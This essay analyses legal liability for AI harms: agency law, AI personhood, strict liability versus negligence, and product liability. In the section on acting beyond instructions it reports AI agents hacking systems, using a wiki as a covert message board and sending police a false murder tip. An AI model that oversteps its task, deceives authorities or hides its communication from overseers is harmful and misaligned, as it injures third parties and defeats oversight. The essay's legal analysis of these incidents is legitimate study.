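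Whether an AI system counts as an agent or an instrument affects who pays. If the brakes fail on a restaurant's van, the restaurant is generally liable only if it neglected them, though the manufacturer may be liable for a defect. If the driver fails to brake, the restaurant pays even if it was careful. So a careful company that deploys an AI system is liable if the system is treated like the driver, and probably isn't if it is treated like the brakes. Examining the system won't settle which it is. Agents ordinarily consent to their role and owe their principals loyalty, and Lior concedes that AI systems do neither in the usual sense. She admits that there is "something inherently false" about the comparison, says it is useful mainly because it leads to strict liability, and would keep strict liability even for readers who reject the comparison. Her position really rests on the practical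 reasons she began with, which concern who can pay for harm, insure against it and prevent it.

### Acting beyond instructions

Lior's claim that AI has no frolics was more plausible in 2020, when she could describe the typical system as having a particular set of skills for specific assignments. The agents of 2026 are general-purpose, and some have done things that nobody assigned. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has admitted that its agents hijacked a German wiki to use as a covert message board and broke into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal, while Google has revealed that Gemini hacked three companies during testing. Lior's 2024 essay is also inconsistent on this point. She accepts that a misaligned system has goals nobody gave it, but a few pages later she says that AI agents serve only the purposes their creators coded into them, even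 when misaligned.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is a less clear case of a frolic than it first appears. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) cites the police, who said Anthropic had told them that the model was running a test in July 2026 that involved interacting with randomly selected websites. It reached a public site for information about unsolved killings and filled in the form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message as saying, "I may have information regarding this case." Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter discarded it as spam before detectives saw it. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

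The damage was so small that there is hardly anything to sue over. If the tip had named an innocent man and the police had arrested him, the control test would be easy to apply, because Anthropic built the model and ran the test, and no separate customer had set the task. The fictive standard would be manageable too, since a person who gives the police invented information about a murder has plainly done wrong. The tip was also arguably within the scope of the job, because Anthropic had set the model to interact with websites and it did so, though dishonestly. Similarly, a courier who lies to a doorman to get a parcel upstairs is still delivering parcels, and his employer may well be liable for the lie. The covert message board is much harder to describe as part of any assigned task.

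The usual test doesn't work well for such cases. Under the Restatement, conduct falls outside the job if it is independent and the employee did not intend it to serve any purpose of the employer. If AI systems have no intentions, they never intend to serve anyone, so a literal reading puts the principal's liability in doubt even for ordinary work. Lior argues instead that an AI has no purposes of its own, so the principal always pays. The wording doesn't settle this, but there is a good practical reason to side with her. When a court finds that a courier was acting outside the job, the victim can still sue the courier. When an AI system exceeds its instructions, the victim can sue only the principal, and a company that escaped liability on this ground would pay least for the systems it controlled worst. The incidents of 2026 undermine Lior's premise that an AI has no purposes of its own,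 but they make it more important that the principal pays.

Courts may not reach that conclusion on their own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts warn that US law may not cover rogue agents at all.

A rule without a frolic exception also needs some other limit on liability, as in cases of hacking. Lior treats a hacker who seizes an AI system as its temporary principal. Because hackers are hard to find, she would then hold the designer, programmer or manufacturer liable, rather than the owner, who can do little to prevent an attack. She offers this only as an illustration. But if the maker must pay even when its security was excellent, it is insuring the public against criminals, and its liability no longer rests on any real control over the system.

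### Making the AI itself pay

The alternative is to make the AI system itself liable. In 2017 a committee of the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might in the long run become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Lior points out that the committee listed this as one option among several and did not propose giving robots rights. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the European Commission left it out of its April 2018 AI strategy.

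The best case for personhood begins with a weak point in Lior's argument. She says AI systems can't be liable because they have no money, but they have none because the law doesn't let them own any. A new company has no money either until its founders put some in. A legislature could require every delivery robot to hold $1 million in assets or insurance in its own name. The cyclist could then sue the robot without having to work out which of three firms had the most control. Such a requirement would also provide money for victims when nobody could trace an AI system to an owner, which the control test can't do.

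Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend a more ambitious version in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They would give advanced AI systems limited private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and bring certain tort claims. They want to prevent conflict more than to compensate victims. An AI system whose goals differ from ours, and whose owners can switch it off or retrain it at will, has little reason to cooperate. If it could trade with people and keep the proceeds, it would have something to lose from conflict.

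Lior replied in 2020 that personhood was premature because AI systems still depended on owners, trainers and programmers. She also warned that duties tend to bring rights with them. She thought that if an AI system can be liable for injuring a human, it seems only reasonable that a human could be liable for damaging the AI. This doesn't follow, because a legislature can impose the first liability without the second. LawAI, for example, has proposed giving AI agents legal duties but no rights.

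Her stronger reply is about incentives. She told Drexel News Blog that there is always a human in the background whom liability can motivate to reduce the risk. A judgment against a robot makes nobody more careful unless some person or company bears the cost. If a company has to fund the robot's $1 million, the law could just as well require the company to buy liability insurance, as it does with car owners. Personhood would mainly add a cap on compensation. If the robot causes $5 million of harm and only the robot is liable, the victims lose $4 million while the firms that built and ran it keep their profits.

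Lior could have made more of this danger, but in 2020 she got the comparison with corporations wrong. She wrote that when a company is insolvent, the sanction falls on its shareholders. In fact, limited liability normally protects them, and courts set it aside only in exceptional cases. The corporation is therefore a better warning against AI personhood than she realised. Her incentive argument is also limited because it assumes that only humans respond to liability, whereas Salib and Goldstein are writing about AI systems that would respond to it themselves.

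Another objection to AI personhood is historical. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI person might have no such officeholder, so personhood alone would not make the law enforceable against it. But Rajagopalan also notes that AI agents sometimes operate with no identifiable human in the responsible position, which is a problem for Lior's claim that there is always somebody in the background.

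Much of the disagreement eases once the question of what an AI system is gets separated from who is responsible for it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to people or institutions without giving the system any legal status. The possible defendants include developers, deployers, integrators and users, according to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker. Gervais and Nay think attribution achieves the practical aims of those who advocate legal personhood for AI. It does achieve the aim of compensation, provided that a responsible person or institution can be found.

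Companies may like the idea of treating AI as a separate legal person because it could shield them from liability. Lior's example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada refused the discount and argued in effect that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026). Lior compares the airline to the Wizard of Oz telling visitors to ignore the man behind the curtain. The tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

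The Air Canada case is good evidence that the defence sounds absurd to a tribunal, but it gives little support to respondeat superior. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. That is ordinary negligence, which Lior considers ill suited to AI for now. The ruling is also a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other courts.

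In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers through the AI summaries above its search results, Techdirt reports. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). This approach is even more direct, because a court can hold a company responsible for what it publishes through an AI system without treating the system as an agent or an electronic person. It is less useful in the cyclist's case, which involves a swerve rather than a statement.

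Lior accepts in her 2024 essay that courts may one day develop legal personhood for AI. She was more specific in 2020, when she wrote that personhood could be "back in the race" once AI systems were no longer judgment-proof. Better engineering alone won't achieve that, because an AI system can't pay damages as long as the law forbids it to own anything.

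## Whether liability should depend on fault

Lior says the person or company answerable for an AI system should pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful, but only until AI is safe enough, and well enough understood, for courts to apply negligence. She doesn't object to fault as a basis for liability, but she thinks courts don't yet have the information to judge it.

### The missing numbers

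Lawyers often express the test for negligence as a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant who omits a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would have prevented, and L is the size of the loss. Lior argues that there is no agreement on any of these three values for AI.

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on extra testing that would reliably catch a fault capable of causing a $1 billion loss. The testing is worth its cost only if the chance of that loss is above 0.2 per cent. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is $1 million and the developer may reasonably skip the test, but if it is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $10 million and skipping the test is careless. Honest experts could defend either probability, and the jury would have no long record of similar accidents for checking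 their estimates, though it might have one in a case about lorry brakes.

Under strict liability, the jury doesn't have to estimate the probability P that the fault would cause the loss. The developer pays the $1 billion if the fault causes the loss, whatever P was, so it has to make its own estimate before release. P is no easier to estimate under this rule, but the company that built the model, and can study it, pays if the estimate is wrong. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) likewise argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

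The difficulty is smaller in practice because juries seldom do the calculation. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer, sued over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour, had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. He found none, because the developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions, which a jury can assess. Lior herself told Axios that when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances alone. That is a negligence argument, and it doesn't require a value for P. Her objection is much stronger where the harm has no familiar human equivalent, or where the developer did everything its competitors do and the plaintiff says they all should have done more.

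### Tigers and one-way risks

Lior's comparison of AI to a tiger makes strict liability easy to understand, but it doesn't show that the rule should apply to AI. The common law treats dogs differently from tigers, holding an owner strictly liable only if they had reason to know that the particular dog was dangerous, though many states have changed this by statute. Lior told Douglas that one of her papers considers analogies to dogs, tigers, small children and disabled people. The law has a different rule for each, so choosing among them requires a reason beyond the analogy itself.

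Her best attempt to supply a reason is *The AI Accident Network* (Lior 2021), an article in the Tulane Law Review. It revives a theory of the legal scholar George Fletcher, who argued in 1972 that people who impose a risk on others should pay for the resulting harm, regardless of fault, if those others do not impose a similar risk on them. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other for harm caused by careful driving. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who do not endanger the pilot in the same way, so the pilot should pay if the plane falls on them. The cyclist with the broken leg is like the people in the houses, because the restaurant's robot endangered her and she hardly endangered the restaurant.

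Critics heavily attacked Fletcher's theory, and Guido Calabresi's approach, which places liability on whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply, became more influential. Lior thinks Fletcher's theory is worth reviving in a networked economy, because people can now harm one another in ways that were not feasible before. She combines it with network theory, the study of how the points in a system are connected, to identify who should be strictly liable. Her approach has some appeal because a fault in a model that runs inside ten thousand products may affect all their users, while none of those users can expose the developer to a similar risk.

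But one-way risks can become mutual. If a landlord and a tenant both negotiate through AI agents, each exposes the other to much the same errors, and Fletcher's reason for strict liability between them disappears. At least for users, this fits Lior's prediction that negligence will replace strict liability as AI spreads. The prediction fits developers less well, since ordinary people will never impose comparable risks on them. On Fletcher's theory, a developer should stay strictly liable until the risk from its models becomes trivial.

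### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes companies bear all the costs of an activity when they capture only part of its benefits. For example, most people who ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe to take have good reasons, but a few intend to harm themselves. If the developer has to pay whenever someone misuses the answer, it will make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified. Weil would rather hold developers liable for the harm and subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy leaves the developer with the same reason to refuse that particular question, which seems right.

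His argument about bankruptcy is more surprising. Suppose a company with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. One disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion, but the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to prefer the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care, which would save it from bankruptcy. This is a serious problem for strict liability in catastrophes, but not for a broken leg, where any of the companies behind the robot could afford the damages.

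*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) adds that victims and users also need incentives to prevent harm. Strict liability gives the injurer strong incentives but gives the victim none. That matters little for a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car, who may not know that AI was involved. It matters more for someone who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool and can decide how far to trust it. Herbosch sees merit in leaving the loss with people who choose to rely on AI when only they are harmed, provided the developer told them clearly what the system could do. He also has reservations about negligence, which may not stop a careful company from doing too much of something dangerous, and he concludes that AI mostly resembles traditional products.

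The British Columbia Law Institute reached a similar compromise for Canada. Its committee, with experts in law, computer science, engineering and medicine, rejected both the idea that AI needs an entirely new law of torts and the idea that strict liability is the only solution, according to Blue (2024), in *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*. The committee therefore shares Lior's confidence in existing law but not her preference for strict liability.

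### Whether product liability avoids the problem

Product liability seems to offer strict liability without the need for new law. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that its test for defective design, like negligence's test of reasonable conduct, avoids the black-box problem because neither depends on how the AI reached its decision. The cyclist could show that a different camera would have detected her at dusk, without explaining how the model works. They would still apply product liability only to some uses of AI.

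But where the plaintiff must also show that the better camera was a reasonable alternative, the court has to weigh its cost against the risk it would have removed. This is close to the Hand formula, and the court would lack the same numbers. Herbosch suggests that courts could avoid this problem by classing inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which liability really is strict. However, bad training data affects every copy of the model, not just one faulty item.

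Lior objects that AI is not "software or a product in the traditional sense". Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether even ordinary software is a product or a service. He adds that product liability depends on commercial sale or distribution, so it wouldn't cover a model that escapes while its developer is using it internally. Legislatures can settle some of this. Axios reports that an EU directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software.

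### Whether strict liability is already available

Lior's preference for strict liability is hard to reconcile with her claim that existing law is enough. Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree about which regime is best, but both say that negligence is the only one that clearly applies to AI developers now. Respondeat superior, Lior's preferred route, normally makes an employer liable only if the employee committed a tort. The more obvious route to strict liability is the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, under which a company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage even if it took every precaution. Renee Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) argues that AI fits this doctrine because its creators admit that they don't know what it can do.

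Under Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is subject to strict liability if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. A sidewalk delivery robot almost certainly fails the first condition, but a model that can help someone design a pathogen might meet it.

The second condition is a problem for any general rule about AI, which more than a billion people use. Weil has answered that the relevant activity is training and deploying the most advanced models, which is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing resources. That's a fair distinction, but an example in the Restatement's commentary weakens it. Supplying electricity counts as common usage even if a single company does it, because its wires run to most buildings in the community. A developer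 whose chatbot reaches hundreds of millions of people looks rather like that company. The commentary also justifies excluding common activities partly by reciprocity, so the idea behind Lior's Tulane article can count against her here.

Another obstacle, according to Ramakrishnan, is that courts generally apply the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The Restatement's commentary places the danger of guns in their improper use, not their sale. This reasoning protects a developer whose customer misuses a model, but it is less convincing when an agent does something harmful that no customer asked for. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

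Weil is Lior's obvious ally, but he thinks the law has to change. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he complains that the negligence inquiry is too narrow. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver of an SUV was speeding or drunk, but never whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company can be negligent merely for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

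Weil doesn't think strict liability is enough on its own either, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it. He wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses. In his example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss was $2 billion, so each victim would receive a further $20 million. The jury would have to estimate a small probability of an enormous loss, a task strict liability was supposed to spare it. Courts now reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil says state courts have the power to change this, but he would prefer legislatures to set the rules in advance.

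The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states published in July, declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous. That would settle the argument about section 20 in any state that passed it. The bill covers only developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, and would make them strictly liable if their models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Other claims, including negligence, would remain available.

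The bill would not help the cyclist. Its threshold is also odd, because it counts separate deaths over twelve months together. If a company's chatbots caused 99 suicides in a year, the families would have to rely on other law, but a hundredth death would bring them all under strict liability. The bill is much narrower than Lior's proposal, yet its drafters still thought a statute was needed.

### From strict liability to negligence

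Lior answers the objection that AI is novel by describing a natural cycle that courts have followed with earlier technologies. In her account, courts at first know little about a new technology, treat it with suspicion and impose strict liability. They shift to negligence as its benefits and risks become clearer. She places AI at the beginning of this cycle.

Her examples support this unevenly. Balloons fit the first half, since in 1822 a New York court made a balloonist who landed in a vegetable garden pay for all the damage, including what the crowd trampled when it rushed in. Aircraft fit best, because many states adopted a uniform law of 1922 that made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, and most later moved to negligence. But legislatures rather than courts imposed much of that early strict liability.

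American courts generally applied negligence to drivers from the start. In 1907 a Georgia court rejected the argument that cars should be treated like ferocious animals, remarking that the thing to fear was "the ferocity of those who drive them". It added that cars are usually harmless until a human intervenes, which is less clearly true of an AI agent, so Lior could distinguish the case. The history is still awkward for her, because she told Douglas that we are now discovering "the seat belts and the airbags of AI", and that negligence will make more sense once we have them. Courts applied negligence to cars for half a century before seat belts became standard.

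Lior cites workers' compensation, which moved away from fault, as an example of adaptation. Injured factory workers originally had to prove their employer's negligence, and usually lost. From about 1910, state legislatures replaced these claims with fixed payments that didn't depend on fault. New York's highest court struck down that state's first compulsory scheme in 1911, and the state had to amend its constitution to restore it. In the 1960s, courts led a similar move from negligence towards strict liability for defective products.

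So the law has sometimes followed Lior's cycle, but it has no general tendency to do so. The cycle also depends on a technology changing slowly enough for people to learn its risks. Developers replace their models every few months, and a good safety record for one model may be weak evidence that a much more capable successor is safe. Lior doesn't say how safe AI must become before courts should switch, or whether they could switch for driverless cars before general-purpose agents.

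Insurance might help by compensating victims before courts settle on a rule. In *Innovating Liability*, Lior (2023) points out that British fire insurers lost money on the first factories, then gathered data, adjusted their premiums and influenced how owners built their mills. An AI insurer could similarly charge a restaurant less if its robots had better brakes. But the insurer has to estimate P and L too, and Lior notes that insurers are wary of events that trigger many policies at once, as a fault in a widely used model could. For *E/Insuring the AI Age*, Lior (2025) interviewed underwriters, brokers and AI users about topics including "silent AI", meaning AI risks that a policy neither includes nor excludes. Douglas cites a report that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI risk is of this kind, so many insurers may be covering risks they have not priced.

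### Where the duty to warn fits

Lior's proposed duty to protect or warn is a negligence rule. In April 2026 she called it a possible alternative or complement to strict product liability. A month later, Lior (2026) wrote that it could shift the debate from whether chatbots are products, services or media to whether a company knew that someone was in danger and did enough about it.

The duty is consistent with Lior's reason for distrusting negligence, because the risks and burdens are easier to estimate here. Once a reviewer has read a user's plans for a shooting, calling the police is a small burden, several lives may be lost, and the company has specific evidence of how likely that is. A jury can judge that without knowing how often AI models fail in general. But this means negligence can already handle some AI cases, which is closer to Abraham and Sharkey's mixture of rules than to strict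 liability for everything until AI is safe.

The two rules are better described as complements, because they compensate for different things. Under strict liability, the families of people killed in a shooting would have to prove that the chatbot helped to cause it. If the killer had confided in the chatbot but its replies had made no difference, the families would get nothing. Under the duty to warn, they could still win by proving that a call to the police would have prevented the deaths.
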